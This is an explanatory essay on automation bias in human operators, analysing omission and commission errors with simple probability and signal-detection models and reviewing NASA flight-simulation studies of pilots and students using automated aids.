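# Omission and commission errors as evidence about the causes of automation bias

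## The two errors and the explanations offered for them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's prompts, or the absence of them, instead of checking the evidence oneself. An aid is any automated system that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person makes the decision. Examples include a cockpit computer that monitors the engines, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a hospital system that warns a doctor about a drug interaction. Most aids are right most of the time, and people often do better with them than without. But when an aid is wrong, people tend to go wrong with it, in two ways.

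A driver using satellite navigation to reach an unfamiliar town misses her exit because the device stays silent, although a large sign over the road names the town. Psychologists call this an omission error, a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it. If the device instead directs her left into a one-way street and she turns in against the traffic, past a no-entry sign, she makes a commission error, which means following an aid's wrong prompt or recommendation although other available evidence contradicts it. The road signs are her independent evidence, meaning information she can consult without the aid. A pilot's independent evidence would be the gauges, and a radiologist's would be the image itself.

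*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) counts an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the automation's output. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may be showing automation bias, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. Similarly, a driver who follows the navigation system past a no-entry sign hidden by fog has made a mistake but not a biased one. The paper would also exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload.

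Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation with NASA's support, distinguished the two errors in 1996. The aviation industry and its regulators had automated flight decks largely to reduce human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka described the worry behind the research, which was that aids might create new kinds of human error instead of eliminating error. An aid that monitors takes over some of the noticing, which can lead to omission errors, and an aid that recommends takes over some of the deciding, which can lead to commission errors.

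Some definitions of automation bias already include a cause. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines it as the omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so on this definition people commit the errors because they stop looking for information. Skitka's definition of a commission error in the NASA report is looser, covering both following a directive without verifying it and following it despite contrary indications. By that definition, a driver who follows a navigation system into a no-entry street makes the same error whether they never glanced at the sign or read it and turned in anyway, so counting such errors cannot show which happened. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias "weak" when people never consult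 the contradicting evidence and "strong" when they know of it and follow the aid regardless.

### The rival explanations

Mosier and Skitka proposed that people check the independent evidence less when they have an aid, because checking takes effort. Their explanation rests on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis from social psychology, which holds that people put as little mental effort into a decision as they can get away with. A usually reliable aid gives them a reason to stop checking. For commission errors, Skitka called this "short-circuited analysis", meaning that the person acts on the prompt before looking for anything that might confirm or contradict it. The same habit accounts for the missed exit, since a driver who waits for the device to announce the exit has little reason to read the signs.

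Complacency, a closely related idea with its own research tradition, means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed that research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

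Researchers can easily forget the standard set by the word "warrant" in the definition. Suppose that *p* is the chance that looking at the gauges would reveal a problem the aid has missed, *L* is the loss if nobody notices the problem, and *c* is the effort of looking plus any loss from what the person neglects meanwhile. A look is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. With a very reliable aid, *p* is tiny, so someone who seldom looks may be checking as often as they should and still occasionally miss a failure. An omission error alone is therefore weak evidence of complacency. Researchers also have to show that the person looked less often than the odds and the stakes justified.

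A person may also look at the sign without taking in what it says, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". This can produce either error, since she may look at the exit sign without noticing the name of her town, or at the no-entry sign without noticing that it forbids the turn. An observer who records only the outcome cannot distinguish this from not checking at all. Asking people afterwards does not help much. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. To tell the two failures apart, researchers need a record of where people looked or which information they opened, and a test of what they took from it.

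In discounting, the person notices that the evidence contradicts the aid but still gives the aid more weight. Perhaps the driver thinks that the street's direction has changed and the device has newer data than the sign. The authority account explains such choices by saying that people follow an aid because they credit it with better judgment than other sources, sometimes including themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues call this deference and see it as placing more trust in the system than its reliability supports. They also describe findings from Skitka's group that suggest when the account applies. Belief in the superior judgment of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong recommendations when the contradicting data were easy to see. In a later study, it predicted commission errors only weakly, and the group's explanation was that vigilance and effort matter far more when the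 information is harder to obtain.

Trust can also lead to errors earlier, by reducing checking. Someone who thinks highly of an aid may never look for contradicting information, and so have none to discount. This is one reason a correlation between trust and error does not favour discounting over reduced checking as an explanation.

Anchoring needs no belief in the aid's superiority. A person who anchors takes the aid's answer as a starting point and moves too little away from it. Say the device estimates a drive of 40 minutes, while the traffic the driver can see would by itself have led her to say 60. If she moves only a quarter of the way towards her own evidence, her estimate is

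40 + 0.25 × (60 − 40) = 45 minutes.

It is reasonable for a user to move her estimate some way towards the aid's figure if the aid has information she lacks. She errs if she gives her own evidence less weight than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues note that clinicians who use decision-support systems often anchor on the systems' lists of candidate diagnoses and on the treatments they propose. A clinician who anchors may believe that she has weighed everything fairly, unlike a driver who discounts the sign.

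The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on groups. People tend to exert less effort on a shared task than on one they perform alone, which is known as social loafing. A person may treat an aid as a partner who shares the job, and so leave the monitoring, and perhaps the verifying, to it. Skitka found some support for this among 39 students who had worked with an aid on a simulated flight task. The more they agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for monitoring, the more errors they had made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But agreement that the aid made their responses more accurate correlated with the errors almost as strongly, at 0.44 and 0.59, and the students answered both sets of questions after the session. The results therefore fit trust in the aid about as well as they fit diffusion of responsibility.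 Diffusion of responsibility could also be a reason people check less, so it is not necessarily an alternative to reduced checking as an explanation.

Action bias is a preference for doing something over doing nothing, whether an automated aid or another source recommends it. Skitka raised it as a problem for her group's own experiments, in which the aid's wrong prompts consistently called for action, while the gauges generally indicated that people should do nothing or do something else. People may have pressed the button because they preferred to act, rather than because the aid recommended it. If so, they should be just as ready to act when a gauge calls for action and the aid advises none.

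The table sets out what each explanation predicts in the two situations.

| Explanation | The aid is silent about a real problem | The aid's prompt is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced checking | Omission error: the person does not look at the evidence | Commission error: the person acts before looking |
| Failure to register | Omission error: the person looks but does not take in the problem | Commission error: the person looks but does not take in the contradiction |
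| Discounting, including the authority account | Omission error only if the person reads silence as "all clear" | Commission error: the person sees the contradiction and sides with the aid |
| Anchoring | No effect, unless the person treats silence as an answer of "normal" | Commission error, or a judgment that moves part of the way towards the aid's answer |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Omission error: the person leaves the watching to the aid | Commission error: the person leaves the verifying to the aid |
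| Action bias | No extra omission errors, and possibly fewer, if the evidence calls for action | Commission error when the prompt calls for action and the evidence does not |

### Why the predictions are lopsided

Reduced checking and a failure to register information can each explain both errors without further assumptions. Anchoring and the authority account both require a message from the aid, but in omission errors the aid is silent. They can explain those errors only if people treat silence as a message that nothing is wrong.

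That supposition is often reasonable. If an aid flags 94 percent of all problems and rarely raises a false alarm, the absence of an alert multiplies the odds of a problem by about 0.06, the share of problems it misses. A driver whose device has announced every turn for an hour can reasonably treat its silence at an exit as some evidence that she should drive on. But she is wrong to drive on if she reads the name of her town on the sign and dismisses it because she is sure the device would have announced the exit. Jovchevski and colleagues include this error in their strong form of automation bias, which covers following the absence of a cue despite known evidence to the contrary.

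Skitka gave this possibility little attention. She took it as "quite clear" that omission errors involve a loss of vigilance, and treated only commission errors as open to competing explanations. The explanation for commission errors then determines whether the two errors share a cause. If people follow wrong prompts because they do not check, both errors are failures of vigilance, but if they check and then discount what they find, commission errors have a different cause. This argument follows from its premise, which is plausible, since a person who is not watching will miss things. But a driver who misses an exit may have overlooked the sign, or may have read it and deferred to the device, and the error looks the same either way. Studies of omission errors therefore need to check what people saw as much as studies of commission errors do.

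Action bias affects the two errors differently, and in a more useful way. When the device stays silent at the exit, its silence suggests carrying on, but the evidence calls for action. A driver who prefers to act should, if she notices the sign, be more inclined to leave the motorway. The preference that makes her follow a wrong prompt to turn therefore protects her, if anything, against the omission. This difference holds only when the wrong prompt recommends acting. If an aid wrongly recommends doing nothing, for example by explicitly reporting that an engine is normal when its gauges show otherwise, a preference for action works against the commission error too.

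### Checking a prompt and watching through silence

Whatever their causes, the two errors also differ in what it takes to avoid them. When a prompt is wrong, the user knows when to check it and usually where to look. A driver told to turn left at a particular corner only has to look at the signs there. To catch a missing instruction, the driver has to keep reading signs for the whole journey, because nothing marks the moment when it matters. Researchers who study alarms make a related distinction between reliance, which means staying inactive while an alarm is silent, and compliance, which means responding when it sounds.

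The flight task in Skitka's report shows how much more effort it can take to catch events without the aid than to verify its prompts. Students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight trials of 500 seconds each, 100 events called for a response. The aid announced 94 of them, six with a wrong instruction, and gave no prompt for the other six. A gauge that entered its red zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if the student did not respond. A student therefore had to look at the gauges at least once every ten seconds, or about 400 times in all, to be certain of catching every gauge event without the aid, and also had to watch the map. She needed only 94 checks to verify every prompt.

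Checking all 94 prompts would have exposed six wrong instructions, so about 6.4 percent of the checks would have found an error. Catching the six silent failures would have taken 400 or more looks, a yield of at most 1.5 percent. Looking half as often would not improve that yield, because a glance every twenty seconds would catch only about half of the ten-second gauge events. A student who wanted to save effort and cared equally about both errors would therefore do best to give up continuous scanning first and keep verifying prompts. She would then make omission errors but few commission errors, even if she trusted the aid's silence and its instructions equally.

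However, the comparison leaves out that a student who scans continuously already knows the state of the gauges when a prompt arrives, and can reject a wrong prompt with almost no extra effort. Good monitoring therefore protects against both errors, while a habit of verifying prompts protects only against commission errors, because it doesn't help the student notice a gauge that goes red without a prompt.

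## What a difference between the errors can and cannot show

Experiments on automation bias usually report the rates of omission and commission errors. Most of the rival explanations could account for almost any pair of rates. A simple model helps show which comparisons can distinguish between the explanations.

### A three-stage model

Suppose that the aid has failed and that the independent evidence would reveal the failure. The user checks that evidence with chance *c* (a probability here, not the cost of a look). If she checks, she registers the contradiction with chance *r*. If she registers it, she overrides it in the aid's favour with chance *w*. She avoids the error only if she checks, registers the contradiction and does not override it, so

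error rate = 1 − *c* × *r* × (1 − *w*).

Reduced checking and diffusion of responsibility both mean a low *c*, and "looking but not seeing" means a low *r*. Discounting means a high *w*. In a yes-or-no decision, anchoring also raises *w*, as does a preference for acting when the wrong prompt calls for action.

Suppose that *c* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.95 in both situations, while *w* is 0.05 when the aid is silent and 0.4 when its prompt is wrong. Out of 100 silent failures, the user does not check in 40 cases, overlooks the contradiction in 3 and dismisses it in 3, which makes 46 omission errors. Out of 100 wrong prompts, she also fails to check 40 and overlooks the contradiction in 3, but she dismisses it in 23, which makes 66 commission errors. Most errors of both kinds come from not checking, but the 20 additional commission errors all come from the higher *w*. The main cause of both kinds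 of error therefore need not explain why one kind is more common.

| Change to the starting values | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 66% |
| *c* rises to 0.8 for both | 28% | 54% |
| *w* for wrong prompts falls to 0.1 | 46% | 49% |
| *c* for wrong prompts alone rises to 0.9 | 46% | 49% |

When *c* rises for both, omission errors fall by 18 percentage points and commission errors by only 11 (from 65.8 to 54.4 before rounding). The share of correct responses grows by exactly a third in both cases, from 54 to 72 percent and from 34 to 46 percent, so the larger fall in omission errors does not show that the manipulation works mainly on them. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, discuss such "removable" interactions, which are differences in the size of an effect that vanish on another scale of measurement.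 The usual statistical test, analysis of variance, does not distinguish them from differences that no rescaling would remove. Researchers who use it to infer separate causes are assuming that error rates change linearly with the hidden variable, which Stephens and colleagues think is probably false.

The last two rows of the table have the same error rates, so an experimenter who counts only errors cannot tell whether people were persuaded to trust what they see or to check more of the prompts. If researchers also measure *c* and *r*, they can calculate *w* from the error rate. For example, if people registered 57 contradictions and followed the aid in 23 of those cases, *w* is 23/57, or about 0.4.

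Even this estimate can mislead when people differ. Suppose that half the users trust the aid, with a *c* of 0.3 and a *w* of 0.7, and half are sceptical, with a *c* of 0.9 and a *w* of 0.1. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4. But the trusting users seldom check, so sceptics register most of the contradictions, and the estimate of *w* is 0.25. An experiment that measures discounting only among people who checked will understate the whole group's tendency to defer.

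### Errors a rational user would make

A high *w* may be justified if the independent evidence is unreliable. For example, a radiologist who sees nothing alarming in a faint shadow may reasonably side with an aid that is right more often than she is.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgments, uses a single number to represent how strong the evidence for a problem seems to a person in one look. This number varies from look to look along a bell curve, with a higher average when there is a problem than when there is none. The difference between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′*. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes a *d′* of 0 as chance performance and a *d′* of 5 as near perfect. The person reports a problem whenever the strength of the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

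Suppose a user has a *d′* of 2 and half of her cases contain a real problem. The evidence averages −1 when there is no problem and +1 when there is one. Without an aid, her best cutoff is 0, and she errs whenever the evidence falls more than one standard deviation from its average in the wrong direction, which happens in 16 percent of cases.

Now give her an aid that is right 94 percent of the time, both when there is a problem and when there is none. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that people in this position use two cutoffs, a lenient one after an alert and a strict one after silence. If both errors cost the same, the formulas in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* place the best cutoff at

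ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d′*,

where *p* is the chance of a problem given the aid's alert or silence. After an alert, *p* is 0.94, so the cutoff is ln(0.06/0.94)/2 = −2.75/2 = −1.38. If the alert is wrong, her evidence scatters around −1, and it exceeds −1.38 about 65 percent of the time. She therefore makes a commission error in 65 percent of such cases. After silence, *p* is 0.06 and the cutoff is +1.38. If there is a problem after all, her evidence scatters around +1 and falls short of the cutoff equally often, so her omission rate is also 65 percent.

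She could not do better by trusting the aid less. When the aid is right she errs in under 1 percent of cases, so her overall error rate is 4.7 percent, compared with 16 percent on her own and 6 percent if she always followed the aid. Yet an experimenter who looked only at the aid's failures would find four times as many errors as without an aid, and might call that bias. In the terms of the three-stage model, her own evidence leans against a wrong alert 84 percent of the time, and she sides with the aid in 58 percent of those cases. The ideal *w* for her is 0.58. (The calculation assumes that her errors and the aid's are independent. If the aid tends to fail on cases that are hard for people too, she will do worse still on its failures.)

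A rational user need not make the two errors equally often either. If only one case in ten involves a real problem and everything else stays the same, the formula gives omission errors in 93 percent of silent failures and commission errors in 23 percent of wrong alerts. A large gap between the two rates can therefore result solely from how rare problems are, or how rare people believe them to be. The relative harm of the two errors also affects the rates. If missing a problem were nine times as bad as responding needlessly, both rates would return to 65 percent.

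Real users fall short of this ideal, though often by giving the aid too little weight. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether images of random dots contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an aid that was 93 percent reliable. Participants did far worse with the aid than an ideal user would have, and their performance was closest to that of the two least efficient of the seven strategies the researchers compared. *Leaving money on the table* reports a similar experiment with 127 people, in which performance fell furthest below the optimum when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. The proposed explanation is that people did not rely more on the aid when they had more reason to.

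One strategy Bartlett and McCarley considered is to settle every disagreement with the aid by a coin flip. The user in the example would then err in 58 percent of the cases where the aid fails, close to the 65 percent under the rational strategy. But she would also overrule many of the aid's correct judgments, and her overall error rate would be 10.9 percent instead of 4.7. Performance on the aid's failures hardly separates the two strategies, so researchers also need to examine the cases in which the aid was right.

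The rational defence weakens as the independent evidence gets clearer. In the next table, the aid and the even odds of a problem stay the same, and only *d′* varies.

| *d′* of the user's own evidence | Errors without an aid | Rational errors when the aid fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 99% |
| 2 | 16% | 65% |
| 3 | 7% | 28% |
| 4 | 2% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.6% |

If evidence is perfectly accurate and easy to read, people who have read it and know its quality have no reason to side with an aid that contradicts it. The gauges in Skitka's student flight task were always right, so noisy readings cannot justify a student's decision to follow a prompt that contradicted a gauge she had just read. A student who did not look at the gauge may still have had good reason not to.

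### How often a rational user would check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to infer complacency from missed failures. A person with several things to monitor cannot watch them all continuously, and should look least often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even the best monitoring schedule will therefore miss some failures. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a compatible assumption in engineering models of monitoring, that how much people process a piece of information depends on its expected value and the effort needed to get it.

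A small calculation shows how many failures an ideal monitor could miss. Suppose that an aid overlooks a fault once every 6,000 minutes on average, that each look costs *k*, and that an unnoticed fault costs 30*k* for every minute it lasts. Someone who looks every *T* minutes pays *k*/*T* per minute for looking. Each overlooked fault lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before she finds it, which adds (1/6,000) × 30*k* × *T*/2 per minute. The total is lowest when

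*T* = √(2 × 6,000/30) = 20 minutes.

If an experimenter allows five minutes to respond to a fault, this ideal monitor will catch a quarter of the faults the aid overlooks and make an omission error on the rest. If the aid improves a hundredfold, the best interval between checks grows from 20 to 200 minutes, and she will miss 97.5 percent of the faults the aid still overlooks. A monitor can therefore miss nearly all of an aid's rare lapses even when she allocates her effort perfectly.

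However, checking rarely is not always rational, so researchers need a norm for how often an operator should check. An operator in the first example who checked only once an hour would make omission errors on 92 percent of the overlooked faults instead of 75 percent. Complacency can't be inferred from either percentage alone, but she is checking a third as often as she should.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplies such a norm for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. When its developers applied it to earlier data, they found that participants whose automation had been constantly and highly reliable had monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This is better evidence of complacency than missed failures are. However,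 the best strategy in this model was the same whatever the automation's reliability, whereas in the calculation above a more reliable aid justifies fewer looks. The same behaviour could meet one standard and fail the other, so a verdict of complacency depends on the penalties the researchers choose. Experiments on fault diagnosis avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers can list the checks each diagnosis requires.

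It can be reasonable to have a low *c* when looking takes time or effort, or a high *w* when the evidence is noisy. Neither reason justifies following the aid against clear evidence that a person has already read.

### Single and double dissociations

To test whether two behaviours share a cause, psychologists often look for a manipulation that affects them differently. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) defines the possible results. A warning that the aid can make mistakes would produce an association if it reduced both omission and commission errors, a single dissociation if it reduced only commission errors, and a double dissociation if it reduced one type of error and increased the other.

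A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate causes, because "unchanged" only means that the experiment detected no change. Suppose that *w* for wrong prompts is 0.95, so nearly everyone who sees the contradiction still sides with the aid. Raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.8 for both errors then lowers omission errors from 46 to 28 percent, but commission errors only from 97 to 96 percent. Few experiments could detect a one-point change, so a shared cause would look like a cause of omission errors alone. This is a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, people make one of the errors so rarely that no manipulation can lower its rate much.

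Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, prefer double dissociations because they require a milder assumption about the measures used. They explain the difference with a barometer. Someone who infers from a still needle that the air pressure has not changed must assume that the needle never sticks, but inferring from a falling needle that the pressure has not risen requires only that the needle does not systematically move the wrong way. Double dissociations rest on this second kind of assumption.

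*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof of what a double dissociation rules out, and the proof can be applied to automation bias. Suppose that both errors depend only on vigilance, and that more vigilance never increases either. If omission errors fall between two conditions while commission errors rise, vigilance must have both risen and fallen. That is impossible, so vigilance alone does not explain the errors.

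The proof does not rule out a single cause that pushes the two errors in opposite directions, such as action bias. The user in the earlier example, with a *d′* of 2, makes each error in 65 percent of the aid's failures. If she becomes readier to act and lowers both her cutoffs by half a standard deviation, her omission errors fall to 45 percent and her commission errors rise to 81 percent. This single change produces a double dissociation. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) had already warned in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic both kinds of dissociation.

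Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking instead for a "reversed association", in which two measures move in the same direction between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. This takes at least three conditions. For example, both errors might fall from the first condition to the second, and then omission errors might keep falling in the third while commission errors rise again. Neither vigilance nor readiness to act could produce this pattern alone, because vigilance would always move the errors in the same direction and readiness to act would always move them in opposite directions.

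State-trace analysis develops this idea into a statistical test. Researchers plot one measure against the other, with a point for each condition, and in the usual version ask whether a curve that only rises or only falls would fit all the points. Stephens and colleagues applied it to 16 sets of results that other psychologists had cited as evidence for separate intuitive and reflective reasoning processes. Most of the original studies had not reported how much scores varied, so the reanalysis had to assume it. Six of the 16 tests showed a significant departure from a single curve under an optimistic assumption, and none did under less optimistic ones. Much of the evidence for two processes was therefore also compatible with a single process.

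Ashby and Bamber object to part of this conclusion. They prove that a curve that never reverses direction rules out a double dissociation but is compatible with single ones, so the test cannot make a single dissociation "disappear". They also show that state-trace analysis measures how many underlying quantities vary between conditions, not how many mental systems produce them. This second limit matters less for automation bias, because the main dispute is whether only checking varies or the weight people give the aid varies too, and these are two quantities whether or not they belong to one system.

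Two single dissociations in opposite directions are much more informative than one. Suppose that, relative to the same baseline, one manipulation lowers only omission errors and another lowers only commission errors. The first condition then has fewer omission errors than the second, and the second has fewer commission errors than the first, which is a double dissociation by Ashby and Bamber's definition. Differences in general vigilance could not produce this pattern. Changes in checking still could, if the first manipulation made people scan the gauges more when the aid was silent and the second made them verify more of its prompts.

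Omission and commission errors may have different causes even if they rise and fall together. A training course might teach people to scan the gauges and also tell them how often the aid's advice is wrong. If the first lesson reduced omission errors and the second reduced commission errors, both would fall for different reasons.

### Correlations across people

Researchers can also ask whether people who make more omission errors make more commission errors too. In the three-stage model, they will if people differ in how much they check. This can be true even when the whole gap between 46 and 66 percent comes from *w*, as in the starting example, because a correlation reflects what varies between people, while a difference in averages reflects what varies between situations. Evidence about one therefore does not settle the other. A positive correlation may also come from something with little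 connection to the aid, such as tiredness or difficulty coping with a second task.

A weak correlation is even harder to interpret. Skitka's flight task had only six failures of each kind, too few to measure a student's tendency well. Suppose that students' true omission and commission rates are perfectly correlated, and that each averages 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of the true rates is 0.04, and chance variation over six events adds about 0.035. Only 53 percent of the variance in each observed score (0.04/0.075) then reflects real differences between students, so the expected correlation between the two scores is about 0.53 instead of 1.

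Two causes can also offset each other's effects on the correlation between omission and commission errors. People who check more should make fewer errors of both kinds, which raises the correlation. People who are readier to act should make fewer omission errors but more commission errors, which lowers it. If people differ in both respects, the two kinds of error may be uncorrelated even though each cause affects both.

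## Pilots and students in simulated flight

Research on automation bias grew out of NASA experiments with checklists. Airline crews work through a checklist at each stage of a flight and whenever something breaks, and engineers hoped that electronic versions would stop crews from skipping items. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested two designs in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, one that required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand and one that sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine four-leg trip, with a paper checklist as the comparison.

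In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) reported how crews handled an engine emergency in what appears to be the same simulation. According to Skitka, who later based a written scenario on the incident, the crews had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged. The automated monitoring indicated one engine, and the traditional instruments indicated the other. Of the crews with the self-sensing checklist, 75 percent shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 percent of the crews with a paper checklist.

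These percentages probably rest on very few crews. If the researchers divided the twelve evenly, four crews used each kind of checklist, and three crews in one group shut down the wrong engine, against one in the other. If the checklist made no difference, and four of these eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine with either kind, a random division would still put at least three of those four in the same group 49 percent of the time (in 34 of the 70 possible divisions).

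Mosier and colleagues concluded that a more automatic checklist discourages crews from gathering information, because they can rely on the aircraft state it displays instead of reading the instruments. They drew the same conclusion about crews who performed the steps from memory. This matters for the authority account because a crew working from memory is not deferring to a computer. If both conditions lead to hasty shutdowns, a habit of acting without looking is a simpler explanation than trust in the computer. The emergency tested only commission errors, so it could not show whether the same habit also causes omission errors.

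### A false fire warning

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published a study in which professional pilots could make both errors. The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which electronic screens have replaced most of the dials. In the study, they made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At several points the automation failed without alerting the pilots, for example by not carrying out a change of altitude or heading. The pilots missed 55 percent of these failures.

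The pilots had one opportunity to make a commission error, when the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. All of them shut the engine down, or "virtually all" according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They knew how to verify the message because, before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that leaving the engine running would be safer if there were no other signs.

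Shutting down an engine on an unconfirmed warning can be reasonable. If ignoring a real fire were 20 times as bad as losing a healthy engine, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. When asked after the flight, the pilots judged that the risks favoured waiting, which counts against this defence, but they no longer had a fire warning in front of them. They may still have shut the engine down because they preferred to do something in an emergency. The study cannot rule this out, because following the false message meant acting.

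The design also prevents a direct comparison of the two errors. A fire warning is urgent, and pilots train to respond to it quickly, while a heading change that fails to happen attracts little attention. The gap between 55 percent and 100 percent may therefore be due more to the events than to the kinds of error. And if every pilot made the commission error, it did not vary between pilots, so the study cannot show whether those who missed more events were also more willing to follow wrong prompts.

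### Signs of fire that were not there

When the pilots explained the shutdown, 67 percent recalled at least one further sign of fire that had not been present. The researchers called this "phantom memory", and a later study with two-person crews found it again. Mosier (2009) notes in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that pilots used these recollections to justify the shutdown.

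Phantom memory is compatible with several accounts of what happened before the shutdown. A pilot may have looked at the engine instruments and seen what he expected to see, thus failing to register the evidence. Another may never have looked, and later filled the gap with the signs that normally accompany a fire. Discounting fits less easily, because a pilot who knowingly trusted the message over normal readings should remember the conflict, although his memory of the readings might later have changed to fit his decision.

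The false memories may also have little to do with automation. People often fill in expected details when they recall a familiar kind of event, and a pilot who had wrongly shut down an engine on a colleague's word might do the same. The study had no group of pilots who received the warning from another source. Whatever its cause, phantom memory also casts doubt on an analysis of incident reports that Mosier describes. Pilots facing equipment problems often reported checking one indicator against another, but they may have falsely remembered some of those checks.

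Mosier attributes phantom memory to "false coherence", a tendency to see information as consistent because one expects it to be. In her terms, a judgment has correspondence if it matches the world and coherence if it is consistent with all the available information. Early pilots relied mainly on correspondence, judging heights and distances by eye. Pilots in electronic cockpits have precise displays but must notice when one is inconsistent with the others.

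In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, several miles short of the airport. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode in which the setting "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The set-ups for the two descents look much alike, as Mosier points out, so a pilot could look at the display and still not see the mistake.

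On this view, omission and commission errors are both failures of coherence. One pilot does not notice that the altitude disagrees with the clearance, and another does not notice that normal engine readings disagree with a fire message. This describes what the errors have in common but does not explain either, because a pilot can miss an inconsistency by not looking or by looking and not registering it. It also does not easily account for a pilot who notices the conflict but believes the message. A later experiment that Mosier summarises suggests that pilots often investigate conflicting information. When they encountered it, they took longer to reach a diagnosis, consulted more information and double-checked more of it. Their search was less thorough and their diagnoses were less accurate under time pressure, which a fire warning also creates.

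### Experience and felt accountability

More experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors in the 1998 study. Mosier attributes this to experience strengthening expectations, which makes false coherence more likely. The finding could also reflect a reasonable adjustment to reliable equipment, since an experienced pilot has watched the automation load thousands of altitudes correctly. The two explanations differ on whether experienced pilots check less often or notice less when they check, and error counts cannot distinguish between these.

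The researchers also tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this manipulation had no significant effect. In an unplanned analysis, they then found that pilots who reported feeling more accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

That result provides little evidence about commission errors, although it is often taken to apply to automation bias in general. If all the pilots followed the false fire warning, the difference in errors must have come from the unannounced events. Pilots who felt accountable therefore checked more and made fewer omission errors, as the reduced-checking explanation predicts, but they shut down the engine like everyone else. They may also have been more careful in general, since the manipulation meant to make pilots feel accountable did not improve performance.

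### Students with and without an aid

The pilots missed 55 percent of the events, but the study could not show how many of those they would have missed without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students' performance with and without automation. Half of the 80 students performed the tracking and monitoring task with the automated aid described earlier, and half performed it without the aid. Skitka's NASA report gives the details of the experiment.

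Students pressed one of two buttons whenever their symbol passed a waypoint, a coloured triangle on the map. When a gauge entered its red zone, they pressed that gauge's button, and when three gauges did so at once, they pressed a reset button. Of the 100 events, 22 were waypoints, 22 were resets and 56 involved a single gauge. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could miss events and give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Everyone practised for ten minutes and received feedback before the eight trials.

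The aid gave no alert for two events of each type, six in all. Students without the aid faced the same six events. Skitka counted a miss only if the student did nothing, because even a wrong button press indicated that the student had noticed something. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events (41 percent) and students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent), a difference of about one and a half standard deviations.

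Skitka concluded that these omissions did not simply reflect a general tendency towards complacency, since unaided students rarely missed the same events. The experiment supports that conclusion, but the aid also made unannounced events rarer. Students without the aid had to find an event themselves every 40 seconds on average, while students with it had only six unannounced events in 67 minutes, or about one every 11 minutes. People tend to miss more signals when signals are rare, even without help from a machine. A third group, with no aid and only six events, would have shown how much of the increase in omissions came from rarity and how much from relying on the aid.

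No similar comparison was possible for commission errors. The aid gave wrong directives at two events of each type, but unaided students had no directives to follow. The researchers could have counted how often unaided students happened to press the same wrong button at the same moment, but this would have measured accidental matches, which were probably uncommon. Without the comparison, the size of the commission problem is still fairly clear, but researchers can't test whether introducing an aid affects the two errors differently.

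Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 percent. Of the 39 students in the analysis, one followed none and nine followed all six. If every student had had a 65 percent chance of following each wrong directive, about three would have followed all six. The students evidently differed in how they used the aid, so the average describes few of them well.

### Better overall, worse when the aid failed

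The aid still improved performance over the whole task. Skitka reported an average of 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events for which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.01 (implied by the total) |
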